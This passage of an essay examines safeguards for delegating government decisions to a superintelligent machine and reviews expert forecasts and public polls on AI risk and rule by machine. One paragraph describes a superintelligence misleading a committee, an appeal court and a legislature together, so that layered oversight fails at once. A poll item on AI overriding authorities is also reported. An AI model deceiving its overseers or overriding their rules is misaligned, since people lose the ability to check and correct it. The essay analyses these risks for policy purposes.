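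Courts have already had to define what "advice only" means. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending, when sentencing criminals. It required warnings about the program's limits and barred judges from letting the program determine the sentence. A judge can follow that rule fairly easily when the program is no better than she is, but it becomes harder when the adviser is nearly always right. Danaher cites evidence that top players on chess teams of people and computers could hurt their team by overruling the computer too often. Ministers who concluded that overruling their machine made decisions worse would end up always following it, like the interest-rate committee.

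A veto leaves routine work to the machine and lets people block particular decisions. A committee could examine a hundred fishing quotas a year, but with ten million tax assessments it would have to check a sample and hear appeals. The veto must also be binding, because a machine that only had to reconsider its decisions could go ahead with them anyway. In the European Union, for example, national parliaments can object to a proposed law if they think it should be left to individual countries, and enough objections force a review. This first happened in 2012, and the European Commission withdrew the proposal. But the rules would have allowed it to continue, and the Commission said it withdrew the proposal because governments did not support it.

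The Romans could appoint a dictator for up to six months in an emergency. According to the traditional account, Cincinnatus took the office in 458 BC, won his war and resigned after sixteen days. Julius Caesar later had himself made dictator for life. A time-limited mandate therefore needs somebody who can enforce its expiry. It should also lapse unless people actively renew it, because otherwise a busy legislature could extend it indefinitely by doing nothing.

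The mandate can also grow in scope even if its term stays the same. Rost expects legislatures to hand over more subjects as the machine succeeds, crises to push it beyond its powers, and connections between subjects to blur the boundaries. A machine that manages cod fishing might reasonably ask to control fuel taxes, because they affect how far boats travel. Each extension could be sensible, so a rule against foolish extensions would not stop the mandate from growing.

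A government could combine the arrangements to manage a fishery. The legislature would set the goal and divide the catch among villages, and the machine would set the annual total for five years. A committee could veto any total, skippers could appeal, and the ministry would keep enough staff to do the work itself. This would answer most of the objections, but it would duplicate some work and lead to some worse decisions when the committee used its veto wrongly.

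Combining safeguards helps less if they can all fail for the same reason. Three independent safeguards that each fail a tenth of the time would all fail once in a thousand cases. But Rost points out that the usual checks on a powerful institution all depend on overseers who can judge its work. If a superintelligence could mislead the committee, it could probably mislead the appeal court and the legislature too, and the chance of all three failing might be much closer to one in ten. The ministry's own survey ships and an automatic expiry date would be useful partly because neither requires anyone to understand the machine. But after twenty good years, people would be tempted to cut both, because the ships would seem a waste of money and the renewal vote a formality.

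## What experts expect and what the public would accept

A legislature could put a machine in charge of fishing or interest rates for five years only if someone had built a machine good enough for the job and voters were willing to try it. Researchers have surveyed AI experts about when such machines might arrive and how badly things might go, and pollsters have asked the public how much authority they would give to AI. The two sets of answers deserve different weight, because experts who give a date for superintelligence are guessing about something nobody has seen, while voters who say they would never accept a machine in parliament are refusing consent that the machine would need, though they may later change their minds.

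### When machines might outperform people

Since 2016 AI Impacts, the research group behind Grace's essay on ants, has run four surveys of people who publish AI research. It asks when they expect "high-level machine intelligence", which it defines as AI that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The table gives the year by which the researchers as a group gave it a 50% chance of existing.

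| When AI Impacts asked | Year with an even chance |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 2042 |

The expected date moved 19 years closer in eight years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers for the 2023 round. The latest round came out in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in leading journals and conferences. About 10 per cent replied, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 responses. These were already old when published, since the researchers had answered before Anthropic opened its office shop.

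AI Impacts also asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The answer was 2098, 56 years after the date for every task. In the 2023 survey the difference was more than 69 years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). This is strange, because an occupation consists of tasks, and a machine that did all of them better could presumably do the job. AI Impacts does not know the reason, but perhaps people think of software when they hear "task" and of a nurse or a judge when they hear "occupation". A government that took the figures literally could not tell whether to prepare for the 2040s or for the end of the century.

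A machine that barely met either definition would not yet be a superintelligence. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the median respondent saw a 60 per cent chance that machines would be "vastly better than humans at all professions" within 30 years of high-level machine intelligence.

### Extinction or disempowerment

AI Impacts also asks for the probability that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023 the median answer was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). In the latest round, Portfolio reports, the median was 10 per cent and the mean 18.3. The change is smaller than the doubled median suggests, because people usually answer such questions in round numbers and the median can jump from 5 to 10 when a fairly small group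 moves up. The mean rose by only about two points.

The wording also combines very different futures. Someone who agrees with Masayoshi Son that people will become like pet fish might answer 90 per cent, because people would have lost power for good, or close to zero, because a well-kept pet has not suffered anything like extinction. The survey therefore does not show how likely the researchers think it is that a machine will govern.

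A small study by the Forecasting Research Institute, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, came closer to that question. It brought together 22 people, including specialists and generalist forecasters, who disagreed about AI risk. They estimated when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the future. The median date was 2045 among the worried participants and 2450 among the sceptics. Weeks of discussion did little to narrow their disagreement.

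More recently, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked a panel of AI experts and a group of superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10 per cent of the world's population within five years. The overall medians below come from *Bloomberg*, Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article, and those for slow and rapid progress come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

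| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| Experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work by 2030. Even in that scenario, a machine that took control without killing anyone would not count as a catastrophe, though an AI error that set off a nuclear war presumably would.

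If progress is rapid, the median expert on the same panel sees roughly a 25 per cent chance that two more of the ten largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 specialists, 23.5 per cent chose the centralization of power as one of their three main concerns for 2025 to 2030. Only attacks with weapons or through computers ranked higher, at 26.8 per cent. These experts seem to take Carvalho's "Humans vs Humans" problem at least as seriously as rule by a machine.

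### How far to trust the forecasts

Since nine in ten of the researchers AI Impacts invited did not reply, the ones who did might be unusually worried or excited. Portfolio adds that people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less than they used to. The choice of respondents can greatly affect the results. When people who had chosen to spend an evening on the subject at a public event at Harvard answered an adapted version of the extinction question, their median answer was about 50 per cent.

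Surveys that ask researchers for probabilities also give a different impression from surveys that ask what worries them. Portfolio mentions another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern. A researcher can put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent and still worry more about faked videos, which already exist. In the AI Impacts survey, 83 per cent were seriously concerned about false information, compared with 46 per cent about powerful AI with badly set goals.

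Even with a perfect sample, these forecasts would be weak evidence about whether a machine would end up governing. Superforecasters earned their reputations on questions that had answers within a few years, and nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to learn from it. AI researchers know how to build models, but the outcome also depends on courts, elections and firms, which most of them do not study. The forecasts do show that many researchers take the risk seriously, since about half of the AI Impacts respondents put it at 10 per cent or more. The respondents disagreed about policy, with 34 per cent favouring faster development over the next five years and 34 per cent favouring slower.

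### What Americans say about superhuman AI

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on AI, commissioned one of the few polls to describe something like a superintelligence before asking about it. The polling firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. According to the firm's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), respondents read that superhuman AI would significantly exceed the best humans at virtually all mental tasks and could "outmaneuver human organizations". Sixty-five per cent said that replacing human decision-making was a good reason not to develop such AI.

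In *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), the Future of Life Institute also emphasises that 64 per cent thought such AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* divides that total into 30 per cent who said never and 34 per cent who would wait until people can control it. People in the larger group might accept the machine one day, though presumably as a tool that obeys them. The institute released the poll together with a public call for a ban, so it had an interest in the combined figure.

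Many respondents seem to have been expressing a general attitude. Between 61 and 66 per cent called each of the six listed dangers a good reason not to build superhuman AI, whether the danger was human extinction or a change in society's values. More than half also called every listed benefit a good reason to build it. Among people who worked in AI, heavy regulation was the most popular approach, but 52 per cent supported unrestricted development, so some must have supported both.

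Among people who scored high on a quiz about AI, 75 per cent objected to machines replacing human decisions, compared with 49 per cent of those who scored low. This gap overstates the effect of knowledge, because respondents earned points for knowing that AI can deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. Someone who had heard mainly bad news about AI would have done well on those questions.

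Polls about extinction vary even more. In a March 2025 YouGov poll cited by the Future of Life Institute, 37 per cent of American adults were concerned that AI could end the human race. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that in October 2025 YouGov asked 1,770 American adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53 per cent said somewhat or very likely. Opinion may have changed in seven months, but it would be odd for more people to expect the end of humanity than to be concerned about it. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a September 2026 poll in which about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk. That poll followed public warnings from people in the industry, and "moderate risk" is also easier to agree to than "likely".

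### Giving an algorithm a seat in parliament

The best-known result in favour of rule by machine comes from IE University in Spain, whose researchers asked 2,769 people in 11 countries in 2021 about reducing the number of national members of parliament and giving those seats to an AI with access to voters' data. NBC Washington reported that 51 per cent of Europeans and 75 per cent of people in China were in favour, while 60 per cent of Americans were opposed. But Protothema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* reports that majorities were opposed in the United Kingdom (69 per cent), the Netherlands (56) and Germany (54). If the researchers questioned equal numbers in each country, the German sample was about 250 people, with a margin of error of about six points, so Germans might have been evenly split.

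The question combined two proposals, cutting the number of politicians and giving their seats to AI, so someone who mainly wanted fewer politicians could easily say yes. It also did not specify how many seats the AI would have. If an algorithm had 20 of 600 seats, the human members would usually outvote it when they agreed with one another.

Two years earlier, IE University had asked a broader question. Its *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* reports that a quarter of Europeans would prefer AI to make important decisions about running their country. In 2021 the university described growing acceptance of technology after a year of lockdown. Some of the increase from 25 to 51 per cent may be real, but the surveys cannot show how much because they asked different questions in different sets of countries.

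### Better decisions and the final say

More recent results come from the Global Dialogues, an online survey that the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project runs in many countries. The survey allows a more useful comparison because it has separate questions on whether AI would make good decisions and whether its decisions should prevail.

| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| AI could make better decisions on my behalf than my elected representatives | 36.6% |
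| An AI system should override established rules or authorities if it calculates a better outcome | 28% |

The higher figure is from the ninth round, in which the Collective Intelligence Project questioned 1,103 people in 69 countries. The lower one is from *Democracy and AI*, the project's review of its year. If the same 100 people had answered both questions, about 37 would have thought AI could decide better, and at least nine of those would have refused to let it override the rules. Those nine or more would agree with Estlund that being right does not make anyone boss. But 28 per cent is a lot of support for a machine that breaks rules. The question's wording may have raised the figure, since a better outcome is hard to oppose, and some people may have pictured an ambulance system ignoring a speed limit rather than a machine ignoring parliament.

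The result on better decisions seems fairly stable. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports nearly 38 per cent for the fourth round, which had 1,052 participants. The project's annual review reports 58 per cent for a version of the question about local representatives. Either the word "local" made a surprising difference or the review contains a mistake. The sample is also too small to compare countries, because it averages only 16 people in each.

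Someone who agrees that AI would do better than politicians may simply think badly of politicians. A person who would rate her representative three out of ten and a chatbot four can truthfully agree, even if she would trust neither with her pension. In the fourth round, more people trusted their chatbot than their elected representative, but they know the chatbot as something that answers politely and has never governed them. The Americans in the Future of Life Institute's poll had just read about a machine that could outwit armies and companies, so the two groups were hardly judging the same thing.

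People also seem to want help with decisions more than they want someone to take over. Participants in the ninth round strongly preferred AI that helped them understand issues and make their own choices. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that most Americans would want a human to help read their medical scans even if AI had proved more accurate. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist there, took this as a sign of distrust, but even someone who trusts the AI could sensibly want both, because a less accurate reader can still catch mistakes. If the AI misses 5 per cent of tumours, a doctor misses 10 per cent and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss only 0.5 per cent, although they may raise more false alarms.

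### Opposing machines while using them

These polls measure how people react to a proposal that governments may never put to them, because control could pass to machines through many small, voluntary steps. An official who tells a pollster that machines shouldn't replace human judgement may still approve a machine's draft budget because the machine is usually right.

Polls already show signs of this difference between opinions and conduct. In the October 2025 YouGov poll, 63 per cent thought AI was likely to become too advanced for humans to control, yet 85 per cent of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. In Bryson Gillette's poll, 67 per cent expected somebody to develop superhuman AI, although most did not want it under present conditions. People who think a change is coming anyway may try less hard to stop it. The public's stated opposition is therefore good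 evidence that a government would struggle to win an open vote for rule by machine, but much weaker evidence that people would refuse each of the smaller steps towards it.
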